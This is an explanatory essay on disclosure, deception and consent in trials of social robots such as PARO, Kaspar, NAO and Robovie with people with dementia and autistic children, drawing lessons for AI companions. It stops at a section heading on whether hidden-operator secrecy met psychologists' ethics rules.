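# Disclosure and consent in social robot trials for dementia care and autism therapy, and what they imply for AI companions

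## Social robots in dementia care and autism therapy, and how trials of them are reviewed

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or animal-like behaviour. Researchers first tried them with autistic children in the late 1990s, and with people with dementia a few years later. Many people in both groups have trouble following a consent form or asking follow-up questions about the robot, so these trials raised problems of honesty and consent that most product designers never encounter. Developers of AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship, comfort or romance, now face similar problems with many more people.

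### The robots

Dementia researchers have studied PARO far more than any other robot. Made by a Japanese national research institute, PARO is a baby harp seal with white fur, about 55 centimetres long and a little under three kilograms. It has twelve touch sensors under the fur, touch-sensitive whiskers and three microphones, according to *Interaction Matters*, a laboratory study of PARO's effect on pain and stress. When someone strokes it, it moves its tail and eyes. It squeals like a seal but cannot crawl. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of assistive devices, adds that PARO's software includes a basic model of emotion, with states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness, and that it can learn to respond to a name. Even people who study PARO can slip into treating it as a creature. *Social robotics to support older people with dementia*, a protocol for a trial at an Italian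 day centre, calls the robot "him" at one point, though this may only be a translation error.

The content of a session depends a good deal on the staff. *Social robots in advanced dementia* (Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues, 2015) describes sessions at a Madrid dementia centre that ran for 30 to 40 minutes, twice a week, for three months. People with milder dementia sat in a circle of nine to fifteen, and those with more severe dementia saw the therapist individually. The therapist greeted them, presented the robot, went over the date and place, and then led exercises in naming colours from flash cards, using a comb and feeling different fabrics. PARO wore a vest with pockets and Velcro that held the cards and objects. At the end, everyone sang a farewell song.

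The same therapists also worked with NAO, a white plastic humanoid 58 centimetres tall that can walk, dance and talk. The team could replace its robotic voice with recordings of a childlike human voice, which patients found easier to understand. NAO performed a script of speech, music and movement, and the therapist used an Android device to decide when it paused, repeated a part, such as a question, or skipped ahead.

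Other robot animals have had much less attention than PARO, the robot seal. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, found 19 studies of robot pets in care homes that met their standards. Fifteen concerned PARO, and the robot cats JustoCat and NeCoRo, the robot dog AIBO and a robot teddy bear called CuDDler had one study each. In many of the studies, a facilitator (a carer, therapist or researcher) introduced the robot and stayed to run the session. But in one American nursing home, researchers put PARO on a table during 35 visits and left people to do as they liked. Abbott and colleagues found some evidence that PARO reduces agitation, but also that some residents, relatives and nurses disliked the robots.

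Pepper is a larger humanoid, about 1.2 metres tall, with wheels and a tablet on its chest. Researchers have tried it with older adults for cognitive training, handing over objects and conversation (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their review, *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, covers 59 studies of humanoid robots, 27 of which included people with cognitive impairment. The studies are mostly small, and 34 of the 59 had 25 participants or fewer.

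Kaspar is the robot most closely tied to autism. *Developing Kaspar* (Wood, Zaraki and colleagues, 2019) describes its history. The first version, from 2005, was a general research robot built around a shop-window dummy of a two-year-old. Researchers soon began using it with autistic children, and engineers at the University of Hertfordshire have since redesigned it several times for them. Kaspar's face has a nose, eyes and mouth but no facial hair or skin colouring. This simplicity is meant to make its expressions easier to read. It plays turn-taking and imitation games. It can turn its body away when a child hits it, and magnets in its hands let it hold a toothbrush or a spoon.

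An adult usually runs the robot. *Extending Robot Therapy for Children with Autism Using Mobile and Web Application* reports on 20 children in Macedonia and Croatia. A paediatrician controlled the robot, Kaspar, from a remote keyboard or computer. In a newer version, the software proposes Kaspar's next action and the adult approves or overrides it.

Wood and colleagues gave Kaspar's neck a transparent cover so that children and adults could see the machinery and would continue to see Kaspar as a robot rather than a small child. They also mounted the speaker in the head to help create the illusion that the voice comes from the mouth. The design therefore combines disclosure (showing or telling the user what the system is and what controls it) with an illusion. Both choices are easy to defend, but it is harder to say how a six-year-old understands the combination.

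### What dementia changes

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking serious enough to interfere with daily life. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause. In the early stages, people forget recent events, struggle to find words and make poorer judgements about money or unfamiliar situations, but many can still discuss a study and decide whether to join it. Later, they lose track of where they are and what year it is, may mistake a daughter for a sister, and find it very hard to hold several facts in mind and weigh them. In the last stages, they lose most of their speech and depend on others for everything. The pace of decline varies between people, and the same person may understand something in the morning but not by evening.

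A resident with dementia may accept on Monday that PARO is a machine and have forgotten the conversation when they meet it on Thursday, so telling them once may not be enough. The trials also include people with severe dementia. The first phase of the Madrid study included 101 nursing home residents with an average age of nearly 85. On a seven-stage scale of deterioration, 44% were at stage six and 37% at stage seven, the most severe.

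### Why robots for autistic children, and who objects

Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others. It often also involves intense interests, repetitive behaviour and unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. Autistic people's abilities vary widely, from those who never speak to those who write dissertations.

The case for robots in autism therapy rests largely on a theory of the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who argues that autistic people have a strong drive to "systemize", or to understand and build systems that follow rules. Other people are hard to understand in this way because they change tone, imply things and rarely do anything the same way twice. A robot can repeat a gesture exactly, with few distracting signals, so a child might practise a skill with it before trying the same skill with a person. The skills are usually turn-taking,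 imitation and joint attention, which means attending to the same object as someone else.

Richardson and Coeckelbergh (2017), in *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD*, set out this rationale and then dispute much of it. They led the ethics team of DREAM, a European project that tested NAO with autistic children and whose plan stated that such children prefer robots to people because robots are "highly lawful systems". But the ethicists saw children in the Romanian experiments repeatedly try to keep their parents close. Autistic adults at a social group in Leicester chose to attend activities about getting on with others, and younger members described being bullied at school, which might by itself explain why a child turns to machines. This evidence comes from informal observations and a dozen interviews with parents, so it hardly refutes the theory, but it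 does count against stating the preference as a fact about autistic children.

Other critics reject the aim as well as the theory. They object to what they call the deficit view, in which autism is a lack of normal social skills that therapy should correct. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) examined 142 papers on robots and autism from 2016 to 2022 and found that 122 aimed at diagnosis or treatment. About 90% left out the perspectives of autistic people. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that includes neurodivergent researchers, cites a survey in which autistic people in Scotland ranked treatments and interventions 24th out of 25 research topics.

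Hundt and colleagues also draw on what the sociologist Damian Milton named the double empathy problem. Autistic people tend to communicate well with each other, as do non-autistic people. Communication problems arise between the two groups, and both contribute to them. Using a robot to drill only the autistic child treats a shared difficulty as the child's fault. The drills may also do harm, because many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or even painful, and learning to hide autistic traits is associated with worse mental health.

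This objection has limits. Rizvi grants that autistic adults have expressed interest in developing social skills, and the parents whom Richardson and Coeckelbergh interviewed were open to any therapy on offer. A game that a child enjoys also differs from training in eye contact. But the objection bears directly on consent, because a parent who agrees to robot therapy accepts a goal on the child's behalf that many autistic adults would not have chosen for themselves. An information sheet that presents the goal as uncontroversial leaves out this disagreement, which a parent would want to know about.

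### What an ethics committee checks

A research ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States) reviews the plan of a study before anyone takes part, and can refuse it or require changes. Its members consider what could go wrong and whether the knowledge is worth the risk, and they read the information participants will receive. They also check who will consent. If participants are children or may lack capacity (the ability to understand and weigh the information and communicate a choice), the committee asks why the study needs them and how researchers will notice that someone is unwilling. Participants must be free to leave without losing their ordinary care. If the researchers plan to conceal something, the committee will normally expect a good reason and a debriefing, in which the researchers explain afterwards what they hid and correct any false beliefs.

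*Feasibility study of a randomised controlled trial* (Mengoni, Irvine and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan to give forty autistic children aged five to ten a course of games, either with a therapist and the robot Kaspar or with the therapist alone. A committee in Cambridge approved the plan in November 2016. Because parents may feel under pressure around the time of a diagnosis, the researchers would wait about two weeks after a referral before contacting the family. Parents would give consent and children, where appropriate, would give assent, with the help of a child-friendly sheet and a picture version. Parents of autistic children and an autistic adult had reviewed the forms. During sessions a parent would watch through a one-way mirror, and the therapist would pause or stop if the child showed distress. A child who withdrew would return to usual care. If a child became too attached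 to Kaspar, sessions would become shorter and less frequent until contact ended.

The researchers testing the robot Kaspar said they would tell each child what would be expected of them in the sessions. But their published protocol, a shortened version of the full one, does not cover what the children would be told about who controls the robot.

In the Madrid trial, an ethics committee approved the consent form, and Valentí Soler and colleagues write that all participants and their guardians or families signed it. They also excluded anyone who was afraid of the robot or the dog, which is at least a rough way of respecting a refusal. But more than a third of the nursing home residents were at the most severe stage of dementia, and the account of recruitment does not explain what the residents' own signatures meant.

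Committees like these review research, but most contact between people and social robots is not research. A care home that buys a PARO robotic seal for its residents has no protocol to submit. Staff still have professional duties, but nobody outside the home has to ask how they will describe the robot. In two of the studies that Abbott and colleagues reviewed, researchers asked care workers about robots already in everyday use outside any trial.

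Consumer products are even less likely to be reviewed. In the United States, for instance, the main federal rules on human research cover studies that federal agencies conduct or support, so a company that tests two versions of a chatbot on its own customers often doesn't need a review committee's approval. Consumer and data protection law may apply, but regulators usually act after the product has reached users.

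### AI companions

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use, or that a company offers, for friendship, emotional support or romance. It is usually an app, such as Replika, or a voice device, but a general-purpose chatbot also counts when someone uses it this way. Unlike PARO, an AI companion has no body and can hold a conversation. People can use it at any hour, with no facilitator present to notice that they are upset or have misunderstood what it is.

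The two kinds of system are now converging, because engineers have begun to put language models into care robots. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, tested ARI, a wheeled humanoid 1.65 metres tall, with 28 older adults at a geriatric day hospital in Paris. The first group used a version with conventional dialogue software, and 10 of 36 exchanges (28%) were free of errors. The second group used a version with a language model, and 66 of 94 (70%) were. The groups contained different people, and the team had improved other parts of the robot between the two tests, so the language model may not explain the whole difference. However, the team used Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023 that is far weaker than those available now, so a newer model might do better. *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention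 in Children with Autism* (2024) examines the same combination for autistic children.

The change affects oversight as well as fluency. A committee could in principle have read every line of NAO's scripted sessions in Madrid before a resident heard it, but nobody can read a language model's replies in advance, such as its answer to a lonely woman who asks whether it loves her.

Three questions therefore apply to both the seal and the chatbot. What do users believe about the thing they are stroking or talking to, and did anyone encourage that belief? Who agreed to its use, and could the user have refused? What happens when the user bonds with it? Many people who accept the robots are uneasy about such bonds. Richardson and Coeckelbergh report a survey of about 400 people, including parents and therapists of autistic children, in which 85% found it ethically acceptable to use social robots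 in autism therapy but only 40% found it acceptable for a child to become attached to one.

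## What people with dementia were told about the robots and what they believed

A resident's beliefs about a robot depend partly on what a carer says when introducing it, and most researchers do not report those words. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, searched six databases for studies from the previous ten years that described how people with dementia reacted to a physical robot. They included 26 studies, covering 21 robots and 558 people with dementia. For each study, they noted how facilitators introduced the robot and talked about it during the sessions, and what the participants said and did.

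### How facilitators described the robots

Only seven of the 26 studies describe how the robot was introduced. In four of them, facilitators clearly called the machine a robot. Researchers introduced CuDDler, the teddy bear, by name, said it was "a robotic bear" and asked each participant whether they would like to get to know it. Swedish carers presented the robot cat JustoCat as a robotic pet, not a live animal, and showed people how to stroke it so that it purred. In a Canadian hospital, a member of staff told a patient called Max, "This is a social robot, PARO; it has sensors in his whiskers." The fullest explanation was of Telenoid, a humanoid head and torso through which a person in another room speaks. Staff showed participants a picture of it beforehand and explained that somebody would be on the other end, then explained this again immediately before the session. They did this even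 though all five participants had severe dementia.

Hiro, a soft robot baby that babbles and cries, is the opposite case. A staff member and an experimenter carried it into each participant's room and treated it as a human baby. At one point the staff member said the experimenter needed help and asked the participant to look after "this baby".

Wang and colleagues count the other two introductions as neutral. In one, a teacher told a group of children and care home residents a story about baby seals, and the researchers then asked the group whether PARO was a living thing, a baby seal or a robot. The other is in *Pet-Robot or Appliance* (Marchetti, Grimme and Hornecker, 2022), a Danish study of an animal-like floor-washing robot called Sanne. Facilitators introduced Sanne seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times as "it", which seems more like a mix of true and false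 descriptions than a neutral introduction.

Thirteen studies give some account of how facilitators talked about the robot during sessions. In eight, facilitators took what the review calls a truthful or neutral approach and explained what the machine was and did. In five, they kept up the illusion that it was alive. In three, they used the robot to motivate people, and in two, they changed the subject when people asked what it was. Some studies belong to more than one group, and the JustoCat study, the Canadian PARO study and the Sanne study each appear in both the truthful group and the illusion group. Max heard that PARO had sensors in its whiskers, but also that PARO liked him and might be trying to say something. The carers who had presented JustoCat as a robot later asked, "Is it breathing?"

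So the figures don't show that eight studies were honest and five dishonest. The split also depends on how one classifies the motivating remarks. One carer got a resident out of bed by telling her that the cat was waiting for her, which treats the robot as alive just as much as saying that it is breathing. If the three studies with such remarks are added to the illusion group, facilitators encouraged the illusion at some point in eight of the 13 studies and stayed truthful or neutral throughout in the other five.

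None of the 26 studies includes a report of a debriefing. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers skipped debriefing or left it out of their papers. Where facilitators had plainly called the robot a robot, there may have been little to correct. But the Hiro team had presented a machine as a baby, so one would expect them to report what they told participants afterwards.

Nineteen of the 26 studies do not describe how the robot was introduced, but this does not show that anyone hid anything. Many facilitators probably used the word "robot" without anybody thinking to mention it in the paper. Four studies are known to have begun with a clear statement that the machine was a robot, so the true figure could be anywhere from four of the 26 (15%) to 23 (88%), depending on how many of the 19 did the same. The rate of four out of seven among the studies that describe the introduction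 is not a safe guess for the rest, since researchers who care about disclosure are probably more likely to write down what they said. Without a description, when a trial finds that residents became calmer, a reader usually cannot tell whether they took the robot for a machine or a pet.

Reports can also mislead about whether anyone uses the robots. *Playfulness and disruptions* (Felding, Teupen and colleagues, 2025) describes five months of fieldwork in a Danish nursing home with robot cats and dogs that cost roughly $110 to $130 each, compared with about $6,000 for PARO. Municipal workers had said the home had introduced the robots successfully, but the fieldworker found them locked in offices or put away in attics and cupboards, because staff worried that something would happen to them in the common rooms. After a few weeks, she began carrying the robots around herself.

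### What residents made of the robots

Play, uncertainty and false belief are different responses to a robot cat. Someone who is playing knows the cat is a machine but treats it as a real cat anyway. Someone who is uncertain hasn't decided whether it is real. Someone with a false belief thinks it is real, and may worry about it as they would about a live cat.

The studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed contain fairly clear examples of each. One resident said of a robot cat that "the poor cat has got two broken legs", and added, "Good job it's not real!" She felt sorry for the cat but knew it was a robot. A woman who had PARO at home seems to have been uncertain. She asked, "Is this child a seal?" Her son or daughter asked where she thought it came from, which didn't answer her question, and she guessed somewhere cold. Two reactions to Hiro's crying are hard to read as a game. A participant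 with severe dementia repeatedly touched its crotch and tried to undress it, and a member of staff thought she was checking its nappy. Someone else who heard the crying said, "I can't breastfeed him."

People often explained a robot's mechanical limits as illness, injury or death. When one group saw a robot dog that moved but did not respond to them, somebody called it "dead, poor old sod". Others thought that Miro, another animal robot, might be sick when it was switched off. A woman asked whether a robot cat was hurt because she had never seen it walk or jump, and hard parts under the fur also suggested an injury. These explanations make sense to someone who assumes the robot is an animal. They also suggest that visible signs of machinery do not always correct that assumption, because a resident can interpret them as signs that the animal is unwell.

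Many residents tried to look after the robots. They asked about food and litter trays and whether to let the cat out. A carer remembered a woman on a puréed diet who enjoyed feeding her robot. This may be harmless and even pleasant, but believing that a robot has needs can also make a person miserable. Some residents thought a cat's meowing was a request and became distressed when they could not work out what it wanted or provide it. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (Persson, Thunman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case described by care workers in Sweden, in which a woman kept worrying that her meowing cat was hungry or in pain. The staff turned off the sound without correcting her belief, and after that she enjoyed the cat and could still feel it purr.

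The review cannot be used to estimate how common such beliefs are, because Wang and colleagues excluded papers that did not describe participants' reactions, and researchers naturally write up the striking remarks. The sample also leans towards people with milder dementia. Among the 164 participants whose severity the review could count, 93 had mild dementia and only 22 had severe dementia. This gap matters because several of the studies suggest that people in the later stages are more likely to take a robot for a living thing.

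### Belief that changes from day to day

One person can also move between the three categories. In the JustoCat study, a participant recognised the cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real one on others, influenced by its purring and breathing. Caregivers in another study said that most residents understood that their robot cats and dogs were not real animals, but that many changed their minds when one moved.

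The same person can also express both views. A patient in the Canadian hospital sang to PARO, asked whether it was a friendly little seal and told it "I love you". While scratching its stomach, the patient also said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." *The Woman with the Dog* (2024), an earlier paper from the Danish fieldwork, describes pet robots that go from machine to living animal "in a matter of seconds" as residents interact with them.

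Memory loss is probably not the only reason for this. A resident who changes her mind when the robot cat lifts its head may remember what the carer said but find the movement more convincing. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with dementia may rely more on fast impressions, such as a purr or a face, and less on the slower reasoning that would correct them, and that the balance varies with the situation. None of the 26 studies tested this hypothesis, but it fits the cases better than the assumption that each resident either knows the robot is a machine or does not.

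Researchers need to ask participants more than once what they believe the robot is, because someone who says "it's a robot" at the start of a session may believe something else ten minutes later.

### How Swedish care workers respond

Carers have no script for responding to these changes. Sweden is a useful place to study how they respond because its official guidance is strict. The Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics stated in 2014 that patients should not be led to think a robot has abilities it lacks. *Robot Dilemmas*, by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, draws on 93 interviews conducted between 2022 and 2024 with staff at 13 nursing homes, mainly nursing assistants, and on visits to eight homes with dementia wards. Robots came up in about two-thirds of the interviews. The paper groups staff responses into telling the truth, staying vague and lying, though few care workers kept to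 one of these.

Only a few said they always explained what the robots were. One of them, an assistant nurse who also introduced new technology to care homes, told residents that "it's a robot that looks like a cat" and invited them to stroke it. She then petted and admired it as if it were a real cat, but found a way to mention again that it was a robot. She conceded that with some residents "you could be introducing this [robot] cat several times a day".

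Most of her colleagues thought this unworkable. One called it "cruel" to keep showing people that the robot was a machine, for instance by pulling back the fur to reveal the battery slot. She compared it to sitting in a cinema beside someone who insists on explaining the special effects. Removing the lifelike behaviour did not always help either. In a few homes, staff muted the robots or switched them off because the noise upset people. One woman, whose robot cat was always switched off, praised it for being so calm and kept a bowl of water and some cat food for it in her room.

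Many staff preferred to follow the resident's lead. Three assistant nurses said that they were not tricking anyone, because it was "their reality" and "not ours". But following a resident's lead could require staff to take active steps to maintain her belief. One resident took her robot dog everywhere and believed that it was a real dog and hers. When it needed cleaning, staff quietly gave her an identical one, and they replaced it twice more when it broke down. Redmalm and colleagues treat this as staying vague, since nobody told an outright lie. But the staff meant her to think that she had the same dog, and she did, so the lack of a spoken lie seems to make little difference.

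Some staff actively pretended that the robots were alive, and admitted it. One interviewee rejected the phrase "white lies" and called them "plain lies". In one home, staff had learned to toss the robot cats gently into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to want company. Other staff asked residents whether they had fed the animal that day. Staff and relatives brought bowls, food and leashes, and some robots had a life story that everyone on the ward kept to. Carers call such falsehoods therapeutic lies when they tell them to spare a person distress or to make care possible. One nurse thought that pretending a toy cat was alive was fairly innocent compared with other lies staff described, such as promising someone a visitor to get them into the shower.

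Redmalm and colleagues describe how someone gave a resident a robot cat as if it were alive. The resident noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to the vet. When she looked more closely, she realised it was a robot and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The researchers present this as a warning against lying.

Persson and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, tell what appears to be the same story, but in their version the care worker had told the resident, whom they call Dora, that the cat was a robot. Dora explored it, noticed its ears and suggested taking it to the vet, and the care worker played along. Dora discovered the truth only after that, and felt tricked. If this version is right, the care worker began honestly and then followed the resident's lead, as many of her colleagues recommend, and Dora was still offended. Both versions reached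 the researchers second-hand, so there is no way to tell which is right. The uncertainty matters because this is one of the few reported cases in which a resident with dementia objected to the deception in her own words.

### The case for shared play

In *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care*, Iversen, Persson and Redmalm (2024) argue that the demand for transparency is based on a misunderstanding of what often happens around a robot. They analysed 211 minutes of video from two Swedish care homes and picked out 20 moments in which residents and carers arrived at a shared idea of what they were doing, 18 of which involved play.

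In one scene, a woman called Lisbet, who had moved in the day before, sees the robot cat for the first time. The carer says, "Have you seen, Lisbet," without saying what it is. Lisbet asks whether it is alive. The carer doesn't answer but holds it out for her to look at and touch, and Lisbet answers "No" herself. She then strokes the cat, speaks softly and calls it beautiful. When it meows, the carer acts surprised and another resident meows back. In a second scene, two residents, Stig and Nora, bark at a robot dog and everybody laughs.

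The argument is roughly that explaining the robot puts the carer in the role of instructor and treats the resident as someone who has misunderstood. A vague introduction lets residents decide for themselves what the robot is, and people who disagree about it can still enjoy it together. Since dementia care aims to keep people sociable, this is a real benefit. Iversen and colleagues accept that transparency is probably necessary when the point is to convey information, but deny that it should also govern play and small talk. Felding and colleagues add that play let residents in the Danish home take the lead, in a place where staff otherwise worked hard to keep everyone calm.

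This argument has considerable merit. Lisbet worked out the right answer herself, and a lecture on sensors would have added nothing. But the argument is much stronger against repeated correction than against an honest introduction. The researchers who called CuDDler a robotic bear also asked whether the person would like to get to know it, and the Swedish nurse who told residents that the cat was a robot also petted and admired it. Both combined disclosure with play. The nurse who complained of cruelty was objecting to carers who repeatedly point out that the robot is a machine, which is different from saying "robot" once or answering honestly when someone sincerely asks.

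The footage also covers a limited range of residents and situations. Carers suggested which situations to film, and the residents had mild to moderate dementia and had agreed to take part. Iversen and colleagues say that vagueness caused no misunderstanding or deception in their material, but they acknowledge that they did not cover residents with severe dementia, solitary use in people's rooms, or the use of robots to calm someone who is agitated. One would most expect such problems in those situations.

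Play can also be unwelcome. In another scene, a resident called Sigrid moves a robot dog towards Cristina and asks whether it is hers. Cristina refuses to answer "such stupid questions". The carer changes the subject to dogs that people used to own, and later jokes that the robot has been trying to flirt with Cristina, who smiles. Iversen and colleagues point out that the carer played down Cristina's refusal, and they defend a right not to play. In the study by Persson and colleagues, a resident called Eva declined the robot cat because it was "too childish", and one care worker said that offering a robot to such a person is like asking whether they want a little doll in their lap.

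Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which facilitators mention the robot's features, such as the sensors in its whiskers, without getting technical. If a resident then takes the robot for an animal, facilitators may go along with this but should not encourage it. Under this rule, a carer could smile when a resident talks to the cat, but could not toss the cat into her lap or ask whether she has fed it. The rule seems sensible, but nobody in these studies tested it, and Dora's story suggests that going along also has risks.

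### Why behaviour often cannot settle what someone believes

The case for play depends on the people involved actually playing, and the scene with Stig and Nora shows how hard that is to establish. Iversen and colleagues present it as a shared fantasy, and it looks like one on video. But Persson and colleagues, describing the same scene, report that Nora later told the researcher, "Stig thinks it is real." She may have been wrong. If she was right, only Nora was playing when they barked at the robot dog and laughed at the same moment, because Stig believed the dog was real.

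Something similar may have happened with Lisbet. Persson and colleagues describe a carer introducing a robot cat in almost the same words to a resident called Elisabeth, who also asks whether it is alive. This may be the same scene under different pseudonyms. In this account, Elisabeth also asks whether the cat pees indoors and whether it is hungry, and the researchers conclude that she is treating it as a real animal. The carer answers that "he" does not pee inside and does not eat any food, which is true but does not tell her that the cat is a robot.

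Even someone who knows a person with dementia well may not be able to tell what they believe about a robot. In the Danish home, a resident called Erik was badly startled the first time the robot cat leaned back, and a member of staff had to tell him that it had not died. On a later day, he gasped with wide eyes when it meowed. He laughed and brushed its fur, and when it leaned back again, he told it that it could come up now. The fieldworker had known him for months and was sitting beside him, but she could not tell whether he was pretending that the cat was real or thought that it was. Felding and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, which makes their account more useful than many more confident ones.

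Counts of behaviour, however careful, do not show what people with dementia believed about a robot. In *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata (2014) filmed 30 residents of a Japanese care facility, 11 of them with severe dementia. The same member of staff brought each resident PARO and, on a separate occasion, a stuffed lion. Two evaluators divided six minutes of each video into ten-second units and recorded whether the resident talked, touched the object, smiled or laughed. Both the residents with mild or moderate dementia and those with severe dementia talked more to PARO than to the lion and showed more positive expressions with it. This is decent evidence that PARO held their interest, although Shibata, one of the researchers, invented PARO and supplied two robots free of charge. But a resident charmed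 by a clever toy and one who believed that a baby seal had come to visit could get identical scores, and the paper does not report what the member of staff said when bringing in either object.

People without dementia also talk to robots, name them and feel sorry for them, usually without being mistaken about anything, so affection is poor evidence of a false belief. A remark that acknowledges the pretence, such as "Good job it's not real", is better evidence that someone is playing along. An action that makes sense only if the robot is alive, such as checking its nappy or worrying all afternoon that a robot cat is hungry, is stronger evidence of a false belief. The definition of deception that Wang and colleagues propose also depends on whether people knowingly play along.

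In most of the studies in the review, researchers, staff or relatives interpreted what a resident thought, even though many people with mild dementia can describe their own experience. Researchers could ask residents directly, but a question like "Do you think it's real?" may plant a doubt or sound like a test, and the answer may change later the same day. Still, we would have learned more about Stig from a few direct questions on different days than from the laughter.

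## Hidden operators in robot therapy for autistic children

The Swedish care workers who let a resident think a robot cat was alive were mostly improvising, but autism researchers have often planned to create a false belief by having a person secretly control a robot that appears to act by itself. Roboticists call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in the story.

### How a Wizard of Oz session works

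*User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) describes one such set-up in detail. The study was about bullying, not autism, and robots conducted 75 of its interviews with children aged 8 to 17. A researcher met the child and a parent in a waiting area and told them that the team would record what the child said and did. Both signed consent forms. The researcher then took the child to a small room, introduced the robot by name as the interviewer, and usually left and closed the door.

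In a separate control room, two people followed the conversation through three cameras and three microphones. One of them, the "director", chose the robot's next line from a script, and the robot's software spoke it aloud. The other, the "producer", switched on the robot's nodding and typed in details the child had mentioned, such as what they had done the day before, so that the robot could ask about them later. These two adults did most of the listening, remembering and choosing of sensible questions that seemed to the child to come from the robot.

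DREAM, the European project that tested NAO with autistic children, also used a hidden operator in its first phase, with 11 children aged three to five. The child faced NAO, and another adult was there to help. In some tasks, the child copied NAO as it moved a toy car or pretended to smell a flower. In others, the child looked for an object that NAO looked or pointed at, or took turns with NAO sorting pictures on a touchscreen. NAO's software had no Romanian voice, so the team played recordings of a person's voice, altered with sound effects. Parents learned about the operator from the consent form.

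Researchers control robots this way for several reasons. Speech recognition works less well for children than for adults (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2016, *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*), so a robot without an operator may misunderstand a five-year-old. An operator can also make a robot do things that engineers cannot yet automate, which lets a team find out whether an idea is worth building. Operators can also give every child nearly the same session.

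But none of these reasons for remote control requires hiding the operator. Secrecy matters only if researchers want to see how children respond to a robot that seems independent, or if believing in its independence helps the child. In the preliminary 2016 version of their ethics report for DREAM, Richardson and Coeckelbergh describe that therapeutic benefit as something the researchers could assess, so it was still a hypothesis at that point.

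Hiding the operator conceals who is acting but does not in itself misrepresent what the robot is. A child can know that NAO is a machine without knowing that someone out of sight is choosing its words. A robot can also give a false impression of itself without an operator. NAO's software includes an idle animation called "breathing", which runs 12 times a minute by default and makes the robot look alive. Some studies both hide the operator and misrepresent the robot. In the bullying interviews, the script had the robot tell children that it spent "a lot of time talking with kids", as if it had a working life of its own.

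When a robot's operator is hidden, the child also does not know who is listening. *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2015) discusses two scenarios from the field's studies with children. One involved telling secrets to robots, and the other involved deception about whether a robot was acting for itself. The two are connected because a child who tells a secret to a remote-controlled robot may be telling it to an adult in the next room. The risk is realistic, since Henkel and colleagues found that children saw robots as socially safer to talk to than adults, although the children in that study knew that the team was recording them.

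### What children believed about Robovie

The secrecy would hardly matter if most children guessed that somebody was controlling the robot. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues asked children about this directly in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012). Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid that an operator controlled wirelessly. Robovie greeted each child by name, talked about the coral in an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball, played "I Spy" and asked for a hug. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet. As scripted, Robovie objected that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of being in there.

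Each child then had a 50-minute interview. Near the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a nearby computer controlled Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Eighty-one percent of the participants said no, and the 15-year-olds were no more suspicious than the 9-year-olds. Kahn and colleagues consider this a strict test, because a child had to contradict another child to count as believing in Robovie's independence. But by then the children had spent most of an hour answering questions about Robovie's feelings and rights, which may have encouraged them to think it acted on its own.

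Sixty per cent of them also said that the robot, Robovie, had feelings, and 57% thought they could trust it with a secret. Only 14% called it a living being, but another 38% would not say either way, and one of them explained that "he's half living, half not". Fifty-four per cent said that it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, though nobody objected to putting a broom there.

The hidden operator probably does not explain all of these beliefs. Robovie was also scripted to say it had feelings, so the researchers misrepresented the robot as well as concealing who controlled it. To separate the two effects, they would have needed one group of children who knew about the operator and another who heard a script without the hurt and fear. (Richardson and Coeckelbergh later advised DREAM against having its robot express distress to get a child to do something.) The children were also older than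 those in DREAM, and Kahn and colleagues did not set out to recruit autistic children, who may reason about robots differently. Still, if most 15-year-olds did not suspect an operator, few four-year-olds probably would.

Kahn and colleagues debriefed every child straight after the question about the operator, so the false belief lasted only a little over an hour.

### How DREAM's ethicists defended the secrecy

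In their 2016 report, Richardson and Coeckelbergh ask whether the child is deceived in a Wizard of Oz session. They accept that there is deception in the sense that information is concealed from the child, but write that "this deception is clinically validated" and that parents know about it from the consent forms. They conclude that some deception is helpful and even needed, and acceptable as long as nobody has shown that it causes harm.

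They wrote this document for discussion within the project and stated that it was not a consensus, so it would be unfair to treat it as DREAM's settled position. The contents list of their 2017 final report has no heading on deception, but the 2016 version sets out the argument openly, so readers can check it.

Researchers normally call a treatment "clinically validated" when trials have shown that it works. To validate keeping the operator secret, a team would have to compare children who knew about the operator with children who did not, but DREAM compared a robot with a human therapist. The phrase can therefore mean little more than that the project's clinicians approved of the practice.

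The proviso about harm is also weaker than the professional rules that Richardson and Coeckelbergh reprint in the same section. These come from the ethics code of the American Psychological Association, which the report misnames as the American Psychiatric Association in the text but lists correctly in its references. Under this code, psychologists have to justify a deception before they begin. They may deceive participants only if:

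- the study's likely scientific, educational or applied value is significant enough to justify the deception, and no effective honest alternative is feasible
- they do not reasonably expect the research to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress
- they explain the deception as early as they feasibly can, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

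The code's debriefing rule also requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know about. They may delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons, but must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm.

### Whether the secrecy met the psychologists' rules

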